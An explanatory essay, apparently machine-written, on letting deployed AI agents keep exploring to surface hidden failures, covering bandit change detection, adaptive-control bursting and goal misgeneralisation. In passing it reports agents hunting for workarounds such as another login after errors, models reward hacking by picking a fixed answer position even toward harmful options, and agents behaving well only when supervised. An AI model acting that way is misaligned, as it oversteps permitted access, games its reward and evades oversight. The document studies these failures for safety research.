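# Continued exploration by deployed AI agents as a way to find unknown failures

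## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep exploring?

Continued exploration means letting an AI agent keep trying actions other than its usual ones after its release, to find out where they lead. An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses actions that affect it, such as a backgammon program, a warehouse robot, or a language model with a web browser and a purchasing account. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but more often a learning algorithm produces it during training, by adjusting the policy until the agent collects more reward, a number that scores how well things went. Deployment comes after training, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use the word to mean putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes decisions in the real world.

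An agent that buys supplies for an office might always order from supplier A, even though it could also order from supplier B. Agents roughly like this already exist. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices whose language-model agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) could browse the web to find and compare suppliers, but it had no payment interface and had to check with a human before buying.

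The purchasing agent exploits when it orders from A because A looks best given everything it knows. It explores when it orders from B to learn how B performs, even though A looks better, or when it gathers information that the task at hand does not require. Exploiting and exploring conflict because the agent sees only the result of the order it places. It can't learn whether B delivers on time from a hundred deliveries by A, but an order from B may arrive late and cost more. Researchers measure the agent's loss as regret, which is the gap between what the agent achieved and what some reference policy would have achieved in its place.

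The simplest rule for mixing the two is called epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that currently looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all available actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are two suppliers, half of the random picks still go to A, so B receives 5% of the orders. That share is the same for paper clips as for a year's supply of printers, because the rule doesn't adjust for what is at stake in an order.

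### Three activities under one name

Epsilon-greedy is a form of forced exploration, in which a rule picks a fixed share of the actions regardless of what the agent estimates is best. The method is designed to make the agent deviate even when it is certain that one action is best, because the agent may be wrong.

In deliberate information-seeking, the agent itself identifies something it does not know and sets out to learn it, by reading reviews of B, requesting a quotation or placing a small sample order. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) divides this skill into two parts. Proactive exploration is deciding when, what and how much to investigate to understand an environment, and adaptive exploration is noticing that earlier findings are out of date and investigating again. In the benchmark's test, a hidden rule determines which of four actions suits each case. Before each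 batch of cases, the agent may make up its own cases and see how every action would score on them. The rule changes partway through without notice. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the best of eight language models scored 67.

The same experiment shows that an agent can explore more without exploring well. When the researchers required a minimum number of probes before every batch, the average number of distinct probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the score fell by 2 points. When they left all past cases in view, so that evidence accumulated without any effort by the agent, the score rose by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues infer that the models choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly. The result does not carry over to epsilon-greedy, because the researchers forced only the number of probes and let the model choose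 their content, and because a probe in this test does no damage, whereas a trial order to B costs money.

An agent can also seek information without a trial. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a purchasing task in which the agent must find the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time. When the agent searches for the binding delivery requirement, it sometimes finds only a planning estimate for a different purchase. A human can help but is not always available. A mentor is a trusted person or system that the agent can ask to choose or show an action. Asking takes little effort and is usually safe, but it can reveal only what somebody already knows, and what suppliers publish about themselves may be false. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace built from real trade listings, where agents can inspect warning signs about a supplier before they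 buy. Some suppliers overstate their quality or understate their delivery times, and agents can discover the discrepancy only after an order has gone through.

The third activity, looking for a workaround after an error, is one that nobody requests. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents often look for another way to finish a task when they run into an ordinary error, such as a missing file or an unreachable web page, and that this searching is associated with unsafe behaviour. If A's ordering page fails, the purchasing agent might look for another login. Because the agent is trying unfamiliar actions, people who read its records may discover faults they had not suspected. But it tries these actions to finish the task, and no one has decided in advance how often it may do so or which systems it may touch.

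### Exploring without learning

An agent can order from B, record what happened and remain exactly as it was. People then read the record and decide what to do about it. Whether an agent tries things is a separate choice from whether it changes in response to what it finds, though discussions of deployed agents often treat them as one. A frozen policy is one that no longer changes after release. In continual learning, the agent's policy, weights (the numbers inside its neural network) or memory keep changing during deployment, with no planned end. An agent may or may not explore under either arrangement.

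Game-playing programs typically do neither. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned before their matches and competed with fixed policies. Behdin and colleagues call this pattern train-then-fix. It suits matches, where trying a move just to see what happens could lose the game.

An agent can explore without learning. The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, ran switchback experiments that alternated between policies for matching drivers to riders and measured the effect of each in live operation. Similarly, a purchasing agent could order from supplier A in odd weeks and supplier B in even weeks while the office manager compares invoices. One of Lyft's policies updated itself, but the method works equally well with two policies that don't update.

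An agent can learn without exploring by using the results of its usual choice to get better at that choice. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 language models ran online shops for a simulated year, bargaining with suppliers and keeping up to 20 notes for later use. An agent that writes down the price it got from supplier A can open the next negotiation at that price. It gets better at buying from A without learning anything about supplier B. (The example does involve some exploration, since a lower opening offer is itself a small experiment.) Even this modest kind of learning proved hard for most of the models. The study examined 8,647 repeat orders of an item from the same honest supplier, and for 16 of the 18 models it found no clear evidence that the agent bargained its prices down over the year.

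Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, keeps exploring and learning after deployment. Its algorithm draws suggestions from a probability distribution, so it sometimes offers one that isn't the most probable. Users accept or ignore the suggestions, and their responses are used to update the policy. According to Behdin and colleagues, this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the service handles over 400 million requests a day.

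A language-model agent can change without any change to its weights, so it is easy to mistake a learning agent for a frozen one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises developers to review successful and failed runs periodically and add the lessons to the agent's standing instructions, memory or tools. If the purchasing agent itself writes "B was late" in a file and reads that file before the next order, its policy has changed even if its weights have not. A team that wants exploration with a frozen policy therefore has to store the results where the agent does not read them. The team still takes on the risk of the trial order, but avoids the risk that the agent draws a bad lesson from it.

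### The purchasing agent's possible failures

Exploration can turn up changes in the world as well as faults in the agent. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in deployment. For systems that make predictions, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y),

where x is the input and y the right answer. For the purchasing agent, x could be an order together with two price lists, and y the supplier that would serve the office best. The price lists may look just as they did in training while B has opened a warehouse nearby and now delivers in a day. In that case x is familiar and y has changed. Prices drift too. In the marketplace of Pan and colleagues, a supplier's current price is a fixed base cost multiplied by a factor that moves with the calendar, the economy, capacity and disruptions,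 so an agent that surveys suppliers once, at the start, may go on buying on outdated assumptions.

When an agent uses tools, one shift can lead to others. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes changes in user requests, available tools, tool outputs and the whole domain of work. A redesigned ordering page may return an error the agent has never seen, and what the agent sees next depends on how it responds. The agent's policy also determines what evidence it collects, so if it buys only from A, it gets records only about A. But a shift is not in itself a failure, because if B halves the price of something the office never buys, the agent's choices are as good as before.

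A failure mode is a distinct way in which the agent produces a bad outcome, such as paying for goods that never arrive. A latent failure is a fault that has not yet produced a visible bad outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent never compares deliveries with invoices. As long as A ships every order in full, the omission does no harm and leaves no trace. Now suppose B, like the fraudulent suppliers in Fan and colleagues' simulation, takes payment for a full order and delivers 60% to 70% of it. The first order to B exposes B's dishonesty and, if someone counts the boxes, a fault the agent has had since its release.

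Some latent failures occur because the agent has learned the wrong goal. If supplier A was the cheapest throughout training, the agent may have learned to order from A when its designers wanted it to buy cheaply. The two goals lead to identical orders until A raises its prices above another supplier's. This is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that coincided with the right one during training.

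An unknown unknown is a case in which the system is confident but wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence because its training images did not represent the dogs it would be used on. The purchasing agent has an unknown unknown if it is nearly certain that B is unreliable, but its records date from before B's new warehouse opened. Deliberate information-seeking is unlikely to find such errors, because an agent with no doubts has no reason to investigate. A forced order to B can still reveal the error, because the order is placed whether or not the agent has doubts.

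That order could also ruin the business. A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which good outcomes are out of reach. Bankruptcy is the clearest example for a buyer. The simulated shops of Fan and colleagues pay for stock immediately and receive the revenue later. In one example, an order costs ¥2,447 on the first day and brings in no cash until day 16. A run ends after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, and four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs. A large prepaid order to an untested supplier could put the purchasing agent in the same position, and it would then have no use for whatever it learned about B.

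### The dilemma as researchers put it in 2016

The standard statement of the problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The paper argues that all autonomous learning agents sometimes have to take actions that do not look ideal on current information, because those actions help them learn about their environment. Such actions are both informative and dangerous because the agent does not understand their consequences well. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but elsewhere a badly chosen action can destroy the agent, as when a robot helicopter hits the ground, or leave it in a state it cannot get out of.

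Amodei and colleagues objected that common exploration methods do not distinguish harmless experiments from disastrous ones. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random, and another family of methods assumes the best about whatever the agent has not yet tried. More sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan over a long period, could do more harm than random actions because a bad plan can compound the damage of a single bad step. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to recognize the danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell without experimenting that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers at the time often programmed fixed rules to prevent disasters, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was adequate when only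 a few things could go wrong and the designers knew them all beforehand, but unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid.

They also recommended doing as much exploration as possible in simulators, but expected that some would probably always have to happen in the real world, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation perfectly. Anthropic gave a similar reason for setting up its shop in 2025, saying that simulations of business "only get you so far".

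In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated exploration as part of learning, something an agent does to improve its own policy. A deployed agent with a frozen policy would instead order from B so that its owners can read the result, but the order is just as real and B may be just as dishonest. The argument for allowing the order is that only a trial can reveal some failures, but the objection is that some trials cannot be undone.

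## What does an agent miss once it stops exploring?

An agent that buys only from supplier A gets records only about A, so supplier B can improve, decline or close without the agent noticing.

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. At each step the agent picks one of several options and receives that option's reward, but never learns what the others would have given. It doesn't know the average rewards beforehand. In the simplest version these averages never change, so the agent can try the weaker options less and less often.

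*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) studies a version in which the averages hold steady for a while, jump without warning, and then hold steady again. One of its examples is a recommender system, where users' interest in an item shifts from time to time but not at every step. A jump may affect only some of the options, and the mathematics is the same whether supplier B has opened a warehouse or an update to the agent's software has broken the connection to B's ordering page. Regret in this model is measured against a policy that always picks whichever option is best at that moment.

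### Why a good algorithm notices late

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is a standard method for bandits whose averages stay fixed. It gives each option a score, which is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, the bonus after t steps is

√(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. Each order from B shrinks B's bonus. Between orders the bonus grows back, but only as fast as the logarithm of t, so the waits get longer and longer. Suppose A pays 0.6 on average and B pays 0.4. By this formula the agent orders from B about once in 60 steps around step 5,000, once in 640 steps around step 50,000, and once in 7,600 steps around step 500,000. If B improves just after one of those late orders, thousands of steps can pass before the agent sees the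 first sign of it.

An agent that explores just enough to do well when nothing changes can be slow to notice when something does. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) recounts a theorem by Garivier and Moulines that quantifies this trade-off. Suppose an algorithm's regret over T steps is R when nothing changes. Then there is a similar problem, with at most two changes, on which its regret is at least cT/R, where c is a fixed constant. To keep R low, the algorithm must rarely pick weak options, and in the second problem one of those options improves while the algorithm isn't trying it. If R grows only like ln T, the regret in the second problem grows at least like T/ln T, nearly in proportion to the length of the run.

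Some algorithms, such as sliding-window UCB, compute their scores from recent results only. B's old results eventually drop out, its exploration bonus rises, and the agent orders from B again. The designer still has to choose the length of the window, and the best length depends on how many changes will occur.

### Forced tries and an alarm

Cao and colleagues add forced tries and an alarm to UCB and call the result Monitored UCB, or M-UCB. The designer chooses the share of forced steps γ, a window length w and an alarm threshold b. With two suppliers, A and B, and a γ of 5%, the algorithm runs in cycles of 40 steps. In each cycle it orders once from each supplier, whatever their scores, and follows UCB for the other 38 steps.

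After each order, M-UCB checks the supplier it has just used. Once it has at least w results from that supplier, it takes the latest w and compares the sum of the older half with the sum of the newer half. If the sums differ by more than b, it raises an alarm, discards its data on every supplier and starts again. The comparison requires no guess about the payoffs before or after the change.

A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses small changes. Let A stand for the number of options (no relation to supplier A) and T for the number of steps in the run. Cao and colleagues set

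b = √(w · ln(2AT²) / 2),

which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a run without changes at or below 1/T. A longer window can reveal a smaller change, but the agent needs more time to fill it.

Only the restart requires an agent that learns, so a team with a frozen policy could still use the forced orders and the comparison, and send the alarm to a person.

Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click data from Yahoo!, with six articles and 432,000 steps, and its regret was 50% to 60% lower than that of five other algorithms. But the alarm probably never went off. With their window of 800 results, the averages of the two halves must differ by about 0.27 to trigger it, and no click rate in the data jumped by as much as 0.1. If it never went off, the lower regret came from the rest of the algorithm and isn't evidence that the alarm helps.

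### The exploration budget

A larger share of forced steps finds changes sooner but wastes more orders. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, work out the best compromise. Let α be the share of forced steps and Υ the number of changes during the run. The agent makes αT forced tries, and each costs at most some fixed amount. These tries rotate among the A options, so each option gets one every A/α steps. If a detector needs d fresh results to notice a change, the agent goes on with an outdated choice for about dA/α steps after each change. Apart from constants, the total cost is

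αT + Υ · dA/α.

The first term rises with α and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at α = √(AΥd/T), where each is √(AΥdT). Since d grows only logarithmically with T, Besson and colleagues give the forced-exploration budget as order √(AΥT). That means trying each option about once every √(AT/Υ) steps.

With two suppliers and one change, the formula gives about 141 forced steps in a run of 10,000, or 1.4%. In a run of a million steps it gives about 1,414, or 0.14%. The number of forced steps grows more slowly than T because forced tries hurt the agent's results throughout the run, while a delay in detecting a change hurts them only once per change. If a longer run still contains only one change, the agent can accept a longer delay and check less often. But an agent that stays in service for years will probably face more changes. If suppliers change once every 10,000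 steps on average, Υ grows in proportion to T, and the right share of forced steps stays at 1.4% however long the agent runs.

Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AΥT) on some pattern of payoffs and changes, so a better algorithm can't avoid this regret in the worst case.

### Setting the budget without knowing the future

To use the formula directly, a designer has to know Υ before the run begins. Besson and colleagues avoid this by starting with a low share of forced steps and raising it after every alarm. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) instead lowers the share as time passes since the last alarm. Its algorithm tries every option once in a short session, then waits longer before each new session. With two options and a simple choice of settings, the sessions start 1, 4, 9 and 16 steps after an alarm, and so on, so 100 of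 them start within the first 10,000 steps. In a simulation with 20,000 steps and four changes, M-UCB with this schedule had the lowest regret of the methods compared. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends the schedule to bandits whose options keep changing state whether or not the agent picks them.

The schedule suits a designer who wants to minimise total regret, but is less suitable for finding faults. After 10,000 quiet steps the next session is about 200 steps away, and after a million it is about 2,000 away. A fault that appears after a long calm therefore takes longest to find. Li and colleagues also offer an optional rule under which the agent ignores an alarm if the best option is still the best. This avoids pointless restarts, but the agent would also ignore the collapse of a second-best supplier.

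Huang and colleagues' method works with any bandit algorithm and any change detector that meet certain conditions, and one proof covers all the combinations. To make this work, they give the results of forced tries only to the detector. In simulations with five options and 100,000 steps, where changes came about 10,000 steps apart, klUCB, a refined version of UCB, had a regret of 8,541 on its own. Adding a detector and a small amount of forced exploration reduced its regret to 972.

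Most of that gain seems to come from the detector and the restarts. Huang and colleagues also ran the combination for ten million steps with and without forced exploration. Average regret was 20,729 with it and 22,260 without it, and the number of changes detected was almost the same. Regret varied nearly twice as much between runs without it, although 20 runs are too few to confirm that difference. The gap in average regret is probably small partly because klUCB tries every option again after each restart. The changes also came at random times, whereas the theorem of Garivier and Moulines concerns a change placed exactly where the algorithm has stopped exploring. Forced exploration protects against that case, so an average over random cases tends to understate its value.

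When an agent has many options, trying each one in turn takes many steps. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that forces tries only on a small set of actions, chosen so that any sizeable change will affect at least one of them. For example, a buyer who can put any three products in one order can check twelve products with four orders. The method also lets a bandit algorithm choose which action in the set to probe next, which shortened the detection delay in the paper's experiments compared with a fixed rotation. MASTER, a well-known rival method, infers a change when its results are worse than they should be if nothing had changed, but according to Huang and colleagues its test does not trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues add that the published proof of its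 guarantee contains an error.

### What it costs to notice, and not to notice

Suppose again that supplier A pays 0.6 per order and B pays 0.4. After 5,000 steps, B's payment rises to 0.9, and the agent runs for another 5,000 steps. With 5% uniform exploration, B gets 2.5% of the orders.

Before the change, the agent places 125 forced orders with B and loses 0.2 on each, for a total of 25. After the change, each order from A loses 0.3 instead. If the agent needs 20 new results from B to notice, at one forced order every 40 steps, it takes about 800 steps and loses about 240 in that time. It then orders mostly from B, and its forced orders from A lose about another 32. The total loss is just under 300. An agent that never tries B again loses 0.3 on each of the 5,000 steps after the change, or 1,500.

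If B never changes, forced exploration costs 50 over the whole run and gains nothing. Exploration is worth the money if the chance of such a jump is above about 4%, ignoring the cost of relearning after a restart.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 20. Twenty results are enough for a person to see a jump from 0.4 to 0.9, but a mathematical guarantee requires many more. The proof for M-UCB requires a window of over 900 results for a jump of this size in a run of 10,000 steps, and collecting that many from B through forced orders alone would take about 37,000 steps. The example also favors plain UCB, which still orders from B about every 60 steps around step 5,000, so good results would quickly raise B's score. The loss of 1,500 applies to an agent that has stopped trying B altogether, such as a frozen policy that always picks A.

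Now suppose the agent orders from A, and the office keeps an account with B as a backup. B closes the account without notice, so its payoff falls from 0.4 to 0. This doesn't change the agent's results, because it was ordering from A anyway. A is still the best option, so the agent's regret from B's failure is zero. Months later, A stops delivering for 500 steps. The agent earns nothing in that time, while a working backup would have earned 200.

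Even then the regret is zero, because the reference policy has to choose between the same two useless suppliers. This standard measure includes only the loss from choosing badly among the options that exist, and leaves out the loss from letting an option disappear when somebody could have repaired it. A forced order to B every 40 steps would have revealed the closed account almost at once, while A was still working and there was time to open another account. Forced orders to a working B lose about 5 per 1,000 steps, so avoiding one such outage would save as much as 40,000 steps of checking would lose. The saving depends on someone acting on the failed order, because a bandit algorithm that simply restarted would go back to ordering from A.

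### The same blindness in control engineering

Control engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1980s. An adaptive controller sets the inputs to a physical system and uses the measured response to estimate how the system behaves. A cruise control, for example, might set a car's throttle and estimate the car's weight from the response. At constant speed on a flat road, the throttle hardly moves, so many weights fit the data equally well. Engineers call inputs persistently exciting if they keep varying enough for the data to determine all the estimates. Without that variation, the weight estimate can drift far from the true value while the car still holds its speed. When the road then gets steep, the controller applies the wrong amount of throttle because its weight estimate is wrong.

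Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* shows how good results can hide a bad estimate. In a simple system, the controller's model leaves out a constant term, a, that affects the real process. The output can settle at exactly the desired value, y₀, while the estimated parameter settles too high by a/y₀. In one case, the estimate settles at 2.4 when the true value is 1.5. With other settings, this resting point is unstable and the output makes sudden large excursions, known as bursts.

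Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, found bursts in several widely known estimation algorithms. The paper's remedy is to feed in signals that mix many frequencies. This amounts to forced exploration, because the controller makes movements that the task does not require and uses the responses to keep its estimates accurate. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, listed bursting among the reasons why practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

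Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that for a wide class of algorithms the worst burst does not shrink with the disturbance that causes it. A tiny disturbance can push the estimate a long way if the input stays weak for long enough. The size of the burst depends instead on how strong the input then becomes and how wide a range of parameter values the designer allowed. In a simulation, Tsakalis alternated 85 time units of weak input with 15 units of strong input. A standard algorithm produced large bursts at the start of the strong phases, and they did not die out over time.

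The bandit agent's estimate of B is only out of date, but the controller makes its estimate worse by continuing to update it from uninformative data. Tsakalis tested a remedy in which the controller stops updating whenever the error is no larger than the expected noise. This considerably reduced the bursts but made errors larger on average. It works when the physical system stays the same. Freezing the estimate does not help the controller detect a change in the system, so if the system changes during a quiet period, the burst still occurs.

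Not every system needs constant exploration. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a controller that tries to cancel every predictable movement in the output. If the controller is right, only random noise remains, and the designer knows how strong that noise is. A harmful change immediately makes the output noisier, so the controller can detect it during normal work. The algorithm explores only at the beginning and after an alarm, and its regret grows with the logarithm of T instead of the square root. Similarly, the purchasing agent can detect supplier A's failures through ordinary orders. It needs forced tries for whatever its ordinary work doesn't touch, such as the backup.

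### What the proofs take for granted

The bandit guarantees depend on a limit to the loss from any single step. Cao and colleagues and Besson and colleagues restrict payoffs to between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues cap the gap between the best option and any other, and they point out that without a cap the worst-case regret can be infinite. The calculation in the worked example uses an average loss of 0.2 for each forced order to B. If one order in a thousand went to a fraudster who emptied the office's bank account, the expected loss from the 125 forced orders before the change would be more than 25.

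The proofs also hold only if the agent can repeat its trials. In a bandit, ordering from B today doesn't change tomorrow's options, so the agent can collect 20 results, or 900, and start again after an alarm. But an agent that goes bankrupt on its third order cannot place a fourth. When such traps are possible, even a perfectly rational agent may have good reason to stop exploring.

The alarm also cannot detect harm that the payoff leaves out. Suppose the payoff measures price and punctuality, and B starts selling the home addresses of the staff who receive its parcels. B's average stays at 0.9 and the two halves of the window still match. If the agent keeps ordering from B, it will keep recording good scores while B sells more addresses.

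## Which failures show only when the agent acts?

When supplier B starts selling staff addresses, the problem comes from a change outside the agent. A latent failure, by contrast, is in the agent from the day of its release. Tests miss it if the agent behaves exactly like one without the failure in every situation they cover.

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. After its release, the robot finds a vase on the counter. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so studying that data for longer would not settle which is right.

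The argument for letting such a robot act, or ask, has four steps:

1. The training data fit more than one policy.
2. Those policies differ only in certain situations.
3. None of those situations occurred in training.
4. So the only way to tell the policies apart is to act in those situations or to ask somebody about them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the ambiguity mathematically. Let U be the training objective and Ũ a different one. Training is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training covers. Suppose that under some other condition, every optimal policy for Ũ performs very poorly on U. Then, if a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it could produce one that competently pursues Ũ under the new condition. The theorem shows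 only that this can happen, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### From CoinRun to language models

The classic experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so going to the wall also meant reaching the coin. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

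An agent that falls into a pit also misses the coin, and the researchers wanted to keep such incompetence apart from pursuit of a wrong goal. They speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where τ is the agent's path through a level, p_agt is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary rule with no aim. Even a clear result leaves some ambiguity. An agent that runs past the coin may be heading right, or it may be heading for a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

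Plaut knows of no systematic study of the effect in language models. But Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built a close counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could answer correctly by either solving the problem or picking A. On 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. The same model got 67% right when the answers were also shuffled in training.

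Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A instead. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model judge found this in 66% of the answers, while a check of the number reached in the reasoning found it in 19%. The preference for A also carried over to other subjects. In one test that offered a harmful option and an honest one, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled questions removed the preference in some models and only reduced it in others.

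The effect therefore exists in language models, but Mishra and colleagues created the ambiguity on purpose, and larger Qwen2.5 models resisted it. The study's rates don't show how common the effect is in commercial agents. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews a related effect, in which training a language model on a narrow subject such as harmful advice can make it misbehave broadly.

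### How well the argument holds

Many policies may fit the same training data, but training methods make some more likely than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. One score per object was enough to predict an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairings. Goals from an early stage of training often persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else.

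Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. This model weakens the claim that only a trial can tell policies apart, though they fitted it to agents they had already watched in the new mazes. Rules of thumb about agents' preferences don't transfer reliably either. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

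*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that a failure can survive training even when the situations that reveal it appear there, as long as they are rare. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese lies elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible result, this mouse passes whenever α is no larger than ε. In the experiments, standard training kept producing corner-seeking mice until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough to prevent the fault.

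Developers who know which two goals to separate can often do so by changing a small share of the training environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run to the wall instead of getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them throughout the level. But developers won't think to move the coin until they realise that the coin and the wall are different goals.

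A search program can help find situations that reveal a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. Every version of the method taught the mouse to go for the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the underlying mazes. The method can expose a wrong goal before release without anyone naming that goal in advance. It requires a simulator that can produce the revealing situation and a reward that is correct in that situation. For the coffee robot, someone would have to put vases in the simulator and decide how much to penalize breaking one.

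Engineers can sometimes find a wrong goal by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees as policies and gives the example of a grid world whose goal stays in one corner throughout training. If no rule in the tree refers to the goal's position, an engineer can see the fault without running the agent. Large neural networks are much harder to read. A language model's written reasoning is easy to read but can mislead, since an inspector who read only Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning would often have found correct mathematics.

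Exploring without rewards can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent moved through 50 of the new levels and saved images, but received no reward information. Afterwards, it reached the coin more often than a standard agent. Images can show that the coin and the wall are no longer in the same place, but not which one the designers wanted the agent to reach, so the agent's preference for the coin must have come from its algorithm and earlier training.

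The agent in CoinRun also revealed its fault without exploring, by doing what it judged best in a situation the researchers had arranged. Exploration is useful when the agent's own habits keep it out of situations that would reveal a fault, as when a robot always works at the one counter that has no vase. The evidence then comes mostly from what the agent does after the exploratory step, because a random jump that happens to land on the coin looks like success but doesn't show what the agent's goal is.

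Some situations are hard to reproduce in a trial. Plaut considers an agent that behaves well under human supervision and badly without it. The distribution shift is then the change from supervised to unsupervised operation, and a trial won't expose the fault if the agent can recognise that it is being supervised.

### Why the detectors missed the coin

An agent that could recognise unfamiliar situations might act as usual and stop only when it met one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with random coins, where it could ask the expert for an action at any step. A detector triggered these requests, and the researchers compared detectors at equal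 request rates.

Five detectors used the agent's action probabilities, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do. They measured the probability or raw score of the most likely action, the same two figures for the action the agent chose, and how evenly the probabilities were spread. The agent did better with any of the five than with no help. However, it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after running past the coin, and rarely asked when it reached the coin.

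The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags whatever falls outside it. It did better than the five action-based detectors, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, also clearly beat those five and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

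The problem seems to come from what the agent had learned to represent. For comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which real developers usually can't do. The controller that received raw images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal representation requested help more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and used ledges as a cue. This suggests that the representation left out the coin. An agent that always runs right can ignore the coin in training without doing worse, and a detector that works from its representation then can't detect that the coin has moved. The raw image contains the coin, but only as a few pixels among changing backgrounds and monsters.

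Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked. Deep SVDD and a method that combines several models did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability q at every step. This rule contains no clock and no test of success, but it makes the agent more likely to ask the longer it goes without finding the coin, because finding the coin ends the level. The chance that the agent has asked within n steps is

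1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

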